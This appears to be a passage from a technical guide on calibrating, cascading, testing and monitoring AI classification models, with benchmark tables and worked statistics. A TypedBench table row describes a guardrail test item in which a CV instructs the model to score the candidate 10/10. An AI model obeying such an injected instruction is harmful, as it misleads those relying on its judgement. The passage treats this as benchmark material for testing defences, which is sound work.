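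These figures come from a classifier that takes little compute and has an average accuracy of 87.6% on news and 62.9% on tweets. A better model would send fewer cases to people. The method uses only the model's probabilities, so a developer could apply it to Jev, but would have to measure again what share of cases goes to people in each language.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

A threshold usually raises the accuracy of the answers that remain, but not equally for every group. Vangala and Navya cite a 2021 paper in which Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed that letting a classifier abstain can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Suppose a model is right on 90% of English tickets and 70% of Welsh ones. If its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well in English but badly in Welsh, a threshold might raise accuracy to 98% in English and only 72% in Welsh. Accuracy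 has risen in both languages, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 26.

The Oromo tweets are an extreme case of this problem. The classifier had seen no training examples in Oromo, and the shared threshold already sent 90.7% of these tweets to people. The classifier was right on only 33.8% of the rest, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Sending so many tweets to people didn't make the remaining answers reliable, because the classifier's confidence was unrelated to whether its Oromo answers were right. A threshold fitted to Oromo sent 96.8% of the tweets to people, which effectively switched off automation for that language.

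More recent studies of decision models, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, have found gaps in how many cases are automated as well as in accuracy. Sending more cases to people is fair to a group only if people are available to handle them. A reviewer has to be able to read Somali to correct a Somali label. If the support company has one Welsh-speaking reviewer and sends that person 40% of Welsh tickets, Welsh customers may avoid wrong automatic replies but wait days for an answer. A Welsh review may also cost more than the £1 average. If it costs £3, the threshold for Welsh tickets should be 0.85 rather than 0.95, provided the company has calibrated the Welsh scores.

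### Passing cases to a stronger model

Instead of going straight to a person, a doubtful case can go to a slower and more expensive model, an arrangement known as a cascade. Rafe and Das give a formula for its accuracy:

cascade accuracy = A₁ + e × Δ.

A₁ is the first model's accuracy on all cases, e is the share of cases it passes to the second model, and Δ is how much more accurate the second model is on those cases. If Jev is right 90% of the time and passes on 20% of cases, and the second model is 25 percentage points more accurate on them, the cascade is right 95% of the time. The cascade beats the second model alone only if the first model is more accurate than the second on the cases it keeps.

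The program can decide whether to pass a question to a second model by comparing the first model's confidence with a threshold. For ordinary errors, this worked better than giving Jev an option to hand the question over. In Ibrahim and Zaki's social-science tasks, a threshold of 0.8 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second model gave 67.4% accuracy on the median task, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model, accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 62.2% for Haiku alone, at 27% of the cost. Ibrahim and Zaki chose the best of six thresholds using the same data on which they measured these results, so a company that has to fix its threshold in advance should expect slightly worse results.

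Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, set the confidence threshold in advance. The models had to decide which of two answers to a question was better. Jev judged each pair with the answers in both orders, the program averaged the probabilities, and pairs with a confidence below 0.90 went to GPT-6 Astra.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Passed on | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
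|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| Difficult questions (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31% | 41% |

The cascade did well because the pairs it passed to the second model contained 85% of Jev's errors. But the overall result comes mostly from the ordinary questions, which made up 83% of the test. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second model, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.70, and the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate on the difficult questions than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of which were difficult.

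They then chose the threshold more cautiously, by applying the two-point limit on lost accuracy to a pessimistic estimate of the loss, which allows for the small sample, rather than to the loss measured on the labelled pairs. If the cascade gets two pairs out of 100 wrong that GPT-6 gets right, and none right that GPT-6 gets wrong, its measured loss is two points, but the pessimistic estimate is 4.3 points, so the threshold has to go up. With about 100 labels, this lowered the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. In a live test on 570 pairs of two new kinds, the cascade with cautious thresholds matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%. It passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

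A weak first model saves even less. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used an open decision model that agreed with the stronger model on only 34% to 66% of cases. Its confidence was usually low, and 92% to 100% of cases fell below the threshold and went to the stronger model.

Savings are also limited when developers ask several questions in one request. In TypedBench, Sharma and colleagues sent a third of the English Laya model's phishing answers to Jev, which closed half the accuracy gap between the two models. But these uncertain answers were spread over nearly all the emails, so almost every email still required a call to Jev. Even a call with a single question cost more than 40% as much as one with all the questions.

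#### Errors that both models make

Passing a case to a second model can correct a mistake only if the second model doesn't make the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, compared Jev with three fast language models at grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have done so 50.3% of the time. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, passing cases from Jev to one of these models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single model. More expensive language models from the same companies didn't do better.

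Some of these shared errors may come from how people graded the texts. On most of the rating tasks, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention. Even if that explains the gap, a company that wants to match human ratings would still have a problem, since every available model would be wrong in the same direction.

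Li and colleagues found that Jev's and GPT-6's errors overlapped much less on difficult questions whose answers can be worked out. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors there, because it could reason through problems that Jev had to judge in a single pass. But in their main comparison, Jev's confidence was 1.00 for 2,332 of the 4,850 answers, and the two models were both right or both wrong on all but two of those 2,332. About 50 of the 2,332 were wrong according to the benchmark labels, and passing them to GPT-6 would have corrected at most two.

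Confidence can also fail to identify the cases worth passing on. Li and colleagues tested pairs in which the worse answer was written in a more elaborate style. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.90, it was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs in which the better answer was the more elaborate one. They also asked Jev to judge whether general chatbot answers contained false statements, without giving it a reference text. Jev was right on 53.5% of these answers, with an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating its errors from its correct judgements. GPT-5.4 was right on 56.0%, with an average confidence of 0.96, so passing cases to it would have helped very little at any threshold.

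## Designing tests that reach rare and unfamiliar cases

Corrections and thresholds depend on the labelled cases used to fit them. A random sample of past cases contains few examples from a small group and none of a kind that hasn't appeared yet. A developer therefore has to search for rare cases and construct unfamiliar ones.

### How little a random sample shows

Suppose 1% of tickets are in Welsh, and a model is right on about 95% of both the Welsh tickets and the rest. The table shows the margin of error on its measured accuracy, in percentage points either way.

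| Random tickets labelled | Welsh tickets among them | Margin, all tickets | Margin, Welsh tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4 | – |
| 500 | 5 | 2 | – |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 2 |

Five hundred labels are enough for a useful overall figure, but the company would need 50,000 to know as much about Welsh. Measuring calibration takes even more labels, because the company needs enough answers at each level of confidence.

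A perfect score on a small sample is also weak evidence. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰). After n cases without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so 30 Welsh tickets without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

The sample can also miss a kind of case completely. If one ticket in 1,000 reports a dangerous fault, a random sample of 500 tickets has a 61% chance of including no such report.

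### Sampling each group separately

Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of labels. The company divides the tickets into groups and takes a random sample from each one. Suppose it labels 500 English tickets and 500 Welsh ones, and the model gets 94% and 80% of them right. The plain average, 87%, would understate overall accuracy, because Welsh tickets make up half of the sample but only 1% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives 0.99 × 94% + 0.01 × 80% = 93.9%.

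The margin of error for Welsh is now 3.5 points. A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about ten Welsh tickets. The overall figure is slightly less precise, with a margin of 2.1 points instead of 1.5. The Texas crash study also lost overall precision by picking narratives partly by Jev's scores.

The company also needs the weights when it measures calibration or fits a correction across groups. If half of the labelled tickets are about safety and the company ignores the weights, the correction will fit a base rate of 50% and return safety probabilities far too high for ordinary traffic.

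Stratified sampling works only for groups that software can recognise before anyone labels the tickets. Software can easily detect Welsh, but a search for "battery" will miss a ticket from a customer who writes that the box in the garage smells of burning. The tickets the search finds may also be easier for the model than the ones it misses. The company also can't sample tickets about a product it hasn't launched.

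### Tests for cases that haven't arrived

For those cases, a developer has to make the test data differ from the calibration data, and each way of doing this tests something different.

| Test design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a whole dataset or source | Whether scores stay accurate on new material | Which difference caused a change |
| Change one factor in matched items | The effect of that factor | The effect of factors nobody varied |
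| Generate items from a stated rule | Whether the model applies the rule to new items | How it copes with real customers' writing |
| Remove a fact or the right answer | Whether confidence falls when it should | How often this happens in real cases |
| Reword the question | How far a result depends on the phrasing | How the model will respond to the next phrasing |

Randomly held-out items from a dataset are a weak test of generalisation because they share their source, style and labelling rules with the training items. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Fomin on classifiers that detect malicious prompts. In that work, testing on held-out items overstated the classifiers' ranking quality by 0.08 to 0.16 compared with testing on datasets left out of training entirely.

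Geuter and colleagues kept seven whole datasets, with 9,212 questions, out of their training data. Their main model averaged 88.2% accuracy on them, about the same as Jev. Outsiders can't check whether Jev trained on those datasets, so the comparison may favour Jev.

A customer can use the same idea without training a model. A company that receives tickets by email, chat and phone can fit its correction on two of these channels and test it on the third, then repeat this for the other two. The worst of the three results probably predicts how well the correction will work on a new channel better than the result of a random split does.

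Matched items help identify the cause of a drop in accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues put 200 tickets into capital letters and changed nothing else, Jev's accuracy on ticket priority fell by 6 points. Matching also reduces chance variation, because the same tickets appear in both versions. If 16 tickets went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, the margin of error on the drop would be about 4 points. With a separate sample of 200 tickets for each version, it would be about 7, so the 6-point drop could be due to chance.

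### TypedBench as a worked case

TypedBench uses every design in the table except leaving out a source. Sharma and colleagues wrote seven generators, programs that produce test items.

| Generator | Ability tested | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Applying a three-part rule | An angry enterprise customer wants a new email address on the account | Priority 3 |
| Phishing emails | Breaking a judgement into pieces of evidence | A password warning from a lookalike domain | Phishing |
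| Passage search | Choosing among up to 255 similar options | How many moons does Saturn have? | The one passage that gives the number |
| Log triage | Using a lookup table and combining two fields | An error in a live service | Alert the engineer on call |
| Policy compliance | Matching a request to a clause | Someone asks for the email address on a roommate's account | Breaks the clause on account details |
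| Guardrail | Telling an attack's method from its harm | A CV tells the model to rate the candidate 10/10 | An injected instruction |
| Tickets in four other languages | Applying the same rule in German, Spanish, French or Hindi | A calm question about a discount | Priority 0 |

Each generator starts from hand-written templates. The person who writes a template also records the facts that decide the label, such as whether the customer has money at stake. The generator fills in names, amounts and dates, adds greetings and typos, and calculates the label by applying the rule in the question to the recorded facts. It makes the random choices for an item's content separately from those for any alteration, so every altered item has an unaltered version that is otherwise identical.

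Nine sets of tests then vary one aspect at a time, mostly on the ticket and phishing items.

| Question | What varies | Result for Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Does confidence match accuracy? | Tickets without the account type; labels made wrong on purpose | Mostly underconfident |
| Is accuracy stable under rewording? | Question wording, option descriptions, option order | Varies by 24 points on ticket priority |
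| Does size matter? | 2 to 255 options; inputs of 128 to 30,000 tokens | Accuracy stays flat |
| Is the model robust? | Irrelevant sentences, typos, capitals, missing options, base rates | At most 6 points lower from changes to the text |
| Do questions in one request interfere? | 2 to 20 extra questions | Chosen team stays the same |
| Do ratings follow severity? | Four series of five increasingly serious complaints | Average rating never falls |
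| Are yes/no answers consistent? | Negated questions; the same question as a choice | Good on anger, worse on phishing |
| Does confidence identify cases to pass on? | The threshold for using a second model | Jev served as the second model |
| Does acting on the probabilities pay? | The relative cost of two kinds of error | Raises costs on ticket priority |

To check the benchmark, Sharma and colleagues deliberately made 5% of the stored labels wrong and left the text unchanged. A model whose answers matched the wrong labels must have had access to the stored answers, but no model's answers matched them.

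Because the labels follow from a rule, the tests can show which part of an answer is wrong. In the policy items, Jev named the right clause 99.3% of the time but rated the violation's severity correctly only 75% of the time. It judged compliance correctly for every request, yet it rated a third of the violations as level 0, which means no violation. Testing compliance alone would have missed these errors.

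The whole evaluation of Jev took about 150,000 requests and cost about $5, so a company could afford to build a similar one around its own rules. The main expense would be writing good templates.

Generated items are less varied than their number suggests. The phishing generator can produce only about 590 different texts, ignoring changes of digits. When Sharma and colleagues generated 6,000 emails to train an ordinary classifier, 273 of the 500 test emails appeared among them word for word. They removed the duplicates before training, and the classifier still correctly answered every question on both the ticket and phishing items. This confirms that the labels are consistent, but also suggests that the texts are more regular than real email.

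Shared templates can also make a result look more certain than it is. On 3,000 new phishing emails, acting on Jev's probabilities cost more than taking its top answers, and the difference was clearly statistically significant if the emails were treated as independent. When Sharma and colleagues resampled whole templates instead, the difference was no longer significant, because a single template had caused the extra cost. The company should count templates as well as items, and add new templates before adding more items from existing ones.

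### One rule in several wordings

Sharma and colleagues wrote the ticket priority rule in six equivalent ways before running any model. Each version listed the same levels of urgency and the same additions for anger and account type.

| Model | Median accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.4% | 70.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, option letters | 67.0% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 56.5% | 47.6% | 66.0% |
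| Qwen3.5-9B, option letters | 52.1% | 33.2% | 58.4% |
| Laya, trained on typed decisions | 38.3% | 34.7% | 41.2% |

Jev's accuracy varied by 24 points across six wordings tested on the same 500 tickets. Even with a separate sample of 500 tickets for each wording, chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 4 points. A tester who used only Jev's worst wording would have found it at most 7 points ahead of Gemma, although their median accuracies are 20 points apart.

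A narrow range of accuracy across wordings can mean that a model is barely using the rule in any of them. This was the case for Laya, whose accuracy varied by less than 7 points. Always choosing the most common level would have been right 33.8% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote three versions meant to mislead, which lowered Jev's accuracy further. One stated the rule briefly and added that most tickets are routine, so 1 is the typical answer. A developer could easily write such a hint into a question in good faith.

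Rewording affects some questions more than others. Jev's accuracy on email urgency was 100% with every equivalent wording, and on phishing it stayed between 98.4% and 99.8%. Wording seems to matter most when the model has to combine several conditions, so developers should test rewordings of those questions first.

#### Option names that contradict their descriptions

Rafe and Das tested how much models rely on the names of options. A two-option question might have an option called "yes", described as "the customer wants a refund", and one called "no", described as "the customer doesn't want a refund". Rafe and Das swapped the names and kept the descriptions and their order. A model that relies on the descriptions should choose the same description as before, which now has the other name.

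On workflow questions, the swap made Jev choose the other description 50.5% of the time, compared with 1.3% when an identical request was repeated. The ranking quality of its probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.31, below the 0.5 of a random ranking, so Jev mostly followed the names. On the question of whether a discussion would turn into a personal attack, 97.2% of its answers changed.

| Model | Workflow answers that changed after the swap |
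|---|---|
| Laya | 91.3% |
| Jev | 50.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.2% |
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 14.3% |
| Four larger open decision models | 4.2–6.5% |

Developers can easily give an option a name that conflicts slightly with its description. Few would write "yes" beside a description that means no, but they might call an option "urgent" and then define it more narrowly than people normally use the word. A case that is urgent in the ordinary sense but not under the definition may then get a confident wrong answer.

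Neutral names avoid the conflict. When the names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of Jev's answers differed from those it gave with properly matched names. Across all the workflow questions, Jev's accuracy was 73.6% with the original names and 73.2% with neutral codes.

### Reporting a range

A single accuracy or calibration figure applies to one wording and one mix of cases. Sharma and colleagues report the median, lowest and highest values across equivalent wordings, and list misleading wordings separately. For Jev on ticket priority, the result is "87% (71–95%)". Testers have to fix the wordings before the test, because they could otherwise make the range as narrow as they like by adding and dropping versions.

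A developer who will use only one wording can choose the one that did best, but should then measure it again on new cases, because part of its lead on the first set of tickets was probably luck.

Each group's result should also appear with its number of labels and margin of error. The lowest result among many groups will look bad even if the model is equally accurate in all of them. If a model is 95% accurate in each of 20 languages and the company labels 100 tickets per language, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 91%. A second sample from the lowest-scoring language will show whether the drop is real.

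A report should give the direction of the calibration error as well as its size, and compare the expected calibration error with the noise floor for each group. It should also give the error rate among answers above the confidence threshold the company plans to use, because only those answers take effect without review.

### Why a good result can mislead

#### Test items seen in training

A model may do well on a test because it has trained on the same items or on others from the same source, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. The open model decider-2b beat Jev on hashtagged posts because it had trained on the same collection. Rafe and Das found that it was just as accurate on the 468 of 498 test posts whose text didn't appear in the training data, so it had learned patterns in the collection rather than individual posts.

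Test items can also leak into the data a developer uses to fit the temperature. For decider-2b, that data contained 201 of the 800 requests in Rafe and Das's test of 150 intents. The leak doesn't seem to have lowered the model's calibration error, which was 0.035 with or without the temperature.

Generating new test items reduces the risk that a model has already trained on the test, but doesn't remove it. TypedBench's items didn't exist when the models were trained, but a developer can now train on output from the same generators. A company's own unpublished tickets are safer, if it hasn't already used them to fit the correction.

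#### Test sets translated by language models

A company with few Welsh tickets might ask a language model to translate English ones for a test. Du and colleagues gave 25 decision models the same questions in a human translation and in a language model's translation, for 23 combinations of benchmark and language. The decision models were more accurate on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

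| Average accuracy | English original | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

In Tamil, accuracy on Belebele fell by 15.3 points with the human translation but only 6.2 with the language model's. Overconfidence was also lower with the model's translation, so a company that tested on model-translated tickets could wrongly conclude that its English confidence threshold was safe in Tamil.

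Du and colleagues suggest that language models stay closer to the English text when translating, which makes their translations easier for other models to process. Another possible reason is that some human translations contain mistakes that make a question harder to answer. Even good human translations differ from what customers write, since a Welsh speaker may mix in English words or leave out accents. Translated tickets can reveal a serious weakness early, but a good result on them is poor evidence that a model will do well on real tickets.

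#### Disputed labels

Wrong labels distort test results most where the model's confidence is high. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 0.99 confidence and gets 10 wrong, which is the error rate that confidence implies. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the test will count about 20 correct answers as errors, and the model's error rate will appear to be about 3% instead of 1%.

Labels that follow from a rule can still be disputed if the rule is unclear. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 answer samples of their items, and its answers matched every label on the items from five generators and 320 of 330 labels on the guardrail items. All ten disagreements came from three templates. One was a role-play request about picking locks, which the rule's list of harms didn't mention. Without those templates, the largest Kev model's accuracy on the risk question rises from 90.3% to 96.1%.

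A company can have a second person check every case where the model's confident answer differs from the label. That person should also check a random sample of the cases where the two match. Otherwise the company will correct only the labels that caused the model's answers to be marked wrong, and the model's measured accuracy will be too high.

#### Pooled scores

Pooling results across tasks can hide the calibration error on a single task, even after a temperature correction. Rafe and Das measured corrected calibration errors of 0.026 to 0.038 for the decision models when they pooled the four social-science tasks, but 0.031 to 0.105 on the individual tasks. For a program that performs only one of the tasks, the relevant figure is the error on that task.

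### What the leaderboards measure

Developers can use public leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, but they can learn little from them about rare cases. The Decision Index, run by members of the open-model community, is one of the largest leaderboards. According to *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), entrants run a public set of 37 benchmarks and submit the outputs, while the official ranking uses private tests run by the maintainers. Keeping those tests private is a sensible protection against training on the answers.

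The public score adjusts each benchmark for guessing. If a model scores s and random guessing would score c, the adjusted score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

with negative values set to 0. A score of 60% counts as 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four. The index is 100 times a weighted average of these values. Calibration error appears separately, as Rafe and Das note, so a model can rank highly with poor probabilities. They also point out that each model uses its own prompts, and that the index doesn't measure the error rate above a threshold chosen on separate data.

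The public benchmarks are all in English. Du and colleagues tested 25 highly ranked models and found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's rank on the index and its rank across 14 languages. Even in English, small differences in rank may mean nothing. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li and colleagues found six open models whose accuracy at judging answers was within sampling error of Jev's 88.3%.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, publishes a different ranking under nearly the same name. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compared that ranking's November scores with how well 14 decision models sorted search results. Drex Max v1.1 was at the top of the ranking but was the worst of the 14 at sorting. Microsoft's model was ninth in the ranking and second at sorting by one of two averages. Fourteen models are too few to estimate the overall relationship, but the example shows that a top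 rank doesn't guarantee good results on a particular task.

#### SO-Arena

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,919 tasks from 40 public sources and scores models separately for capability and reliability. The tasks cover 11 areas, including safety, code and the use of software tools. For nine of the areas, it sorts the tasks by difficulty and uses only the hardest for the capability score.

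Some of those hardest sets are small. The one for checking whether a task is complete has only 20 items, built from five basic tasks, yet it counts for one eleventh of the overall score. Jev got 4 of the 20 right. Four more right answers would have raised its overall score by 1.8 points, enough to move it from sixth to fifth among the 18 decision models ranked for reliability. Difficulty is also different from rarity, so a model may be good at hard mathematics and still misread an easy ticket about an unfamiliar product.

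The reliability score combines two tests. The first measures how often the model keeps its answer when each question's options are put in 12 other orders. The second measures how well the model's probabilities distinguish questions that include the right option from the same questions without it (its ranking quality). A model that keeps its answer in 90% of the reorderings of four-option questions scores (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.87 on the first test. If its ranking quality is 0.80, it scores 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60 on the second. Its reliability score is the square root of the product of these two scores, 0.72.

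The most capable decision model ranked seventh in reliability, and the two most reliable, JevAny-27B and Jev, ranked eighth and sixth in capability. Capable models usually kept their answers when the order changed, but models with similar capability differed widely at detecting a missing answer, so developers have to test that directly.

Neither part of the reliability score measures calibration. Making all of a model's probabilities more extreme would leave its top answers and rankings the same, so the score wouldn't change even if the model became badly overconfident. Some of the labels also come from models, including 100 of the 500 safety labels.

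### Monitoring a model in use

A test covers one version of a model and cases from one period, so the company has to watch for changes in the model and the cases once the software is running.

#### A fixed check set

A developer can check whether a model has changed by sending it the same questions at regular intervals. Sharma and colleagues did this with 200 items at the start of each session with Jev, planning to separate the results from before and after any change in the answers. They found no drift, but their tests covered only a short period and a single version, Jev 1.13.

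Customers who don't specify a version can be moved to a new one without notice. Rafe and Das avoided this by requesting Jev 1.13.0 by number instead of using the name "jev-latest". *Typed Decision Models* found that nearly all the early studies had tested the same version, so those studies couldn't show whether a correction fitted on one version works on the next. A customer should rerun the calibration tests before switching versions.

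Small differences are normal. *Typed Decision Models* reports a study in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the same requests. If about 1% of answers change by chance, a test of 200 questions will produce around two changes on average, and the chance of seven or more is below 1%. Seven changes would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. The company should also compare the probabilities, because a new version could give the same answer with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.91, which could let more cases past the threshold.

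The check set should include Welsh tickets, tickets with missing facts and questions with no right option, because an update could change the results for only those cases. But a fixed set can't detect changes in what customers send.

#### Signals that need no labels

Software can track those changes without anyone checking the answers. Useful signals include the share of tickets in each language, the share of answers for each team, the average confidence and the share of answers above the threshold. Suppose 60% of tickets normally get an answer above the threshold, but one week only 52% of 1,000 do. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance, so someone should read a sample of the tickets. An unusual number of contradictory yes/no answers is also a reason to read a sample.

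None of these signals can establish that the scores are calibrated. If disputed charges move to a new fraud team and nobody updates the question, the right answer for those tickets changes, but the tickets, the probabilities and every signal calculated from them stay the same.

The signals can also miss a change in the mix of tickets. In the earlier example where duplicate charges became rare, the true share of refund requests fell to 54%, but the average score was still 0.70. A signal based on the tickets' wording might have detected this change, but it couldn't have measured how far off the scores were. Changes that the model handles well can also trigger such a signal.

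#### Labelling a random share of accepted answers

To measure calibration in use, the company has to keep labelling tickets. Reviewers already see the tickets where the model's confidence is below the threshold, but errors above it go unseen unless a customer complains. The company should therefore also send reviewers a random share of the accepted answers. Reviewers should decide on an answer before they see the model's, since a confident suggestion could influence them.

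Suppose the company expects 4% of accepted answers to be wrong and checks 300 a month. It should find about 12 errors a month. If it investigates whenever it finds 19 or more, it will raise a false alarm in about 3% of months, and it will have a nearly 90% chance of detecting a doubled error rate in the first month. Smaller increases will take several months to detect.

If 1% of accepted tickets are in Welsh, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three, so the company can check 50 accepted Welsh tickets a month as a separate sample and weight them when it calculates the overall rate. It should still check the general random sample, which can also reveal kinds of ticket that nobody thought to look for. If a kind makes up one in 1,000 accepted tickets, a monthly sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including it, and a year of these samples has a 97% chance.
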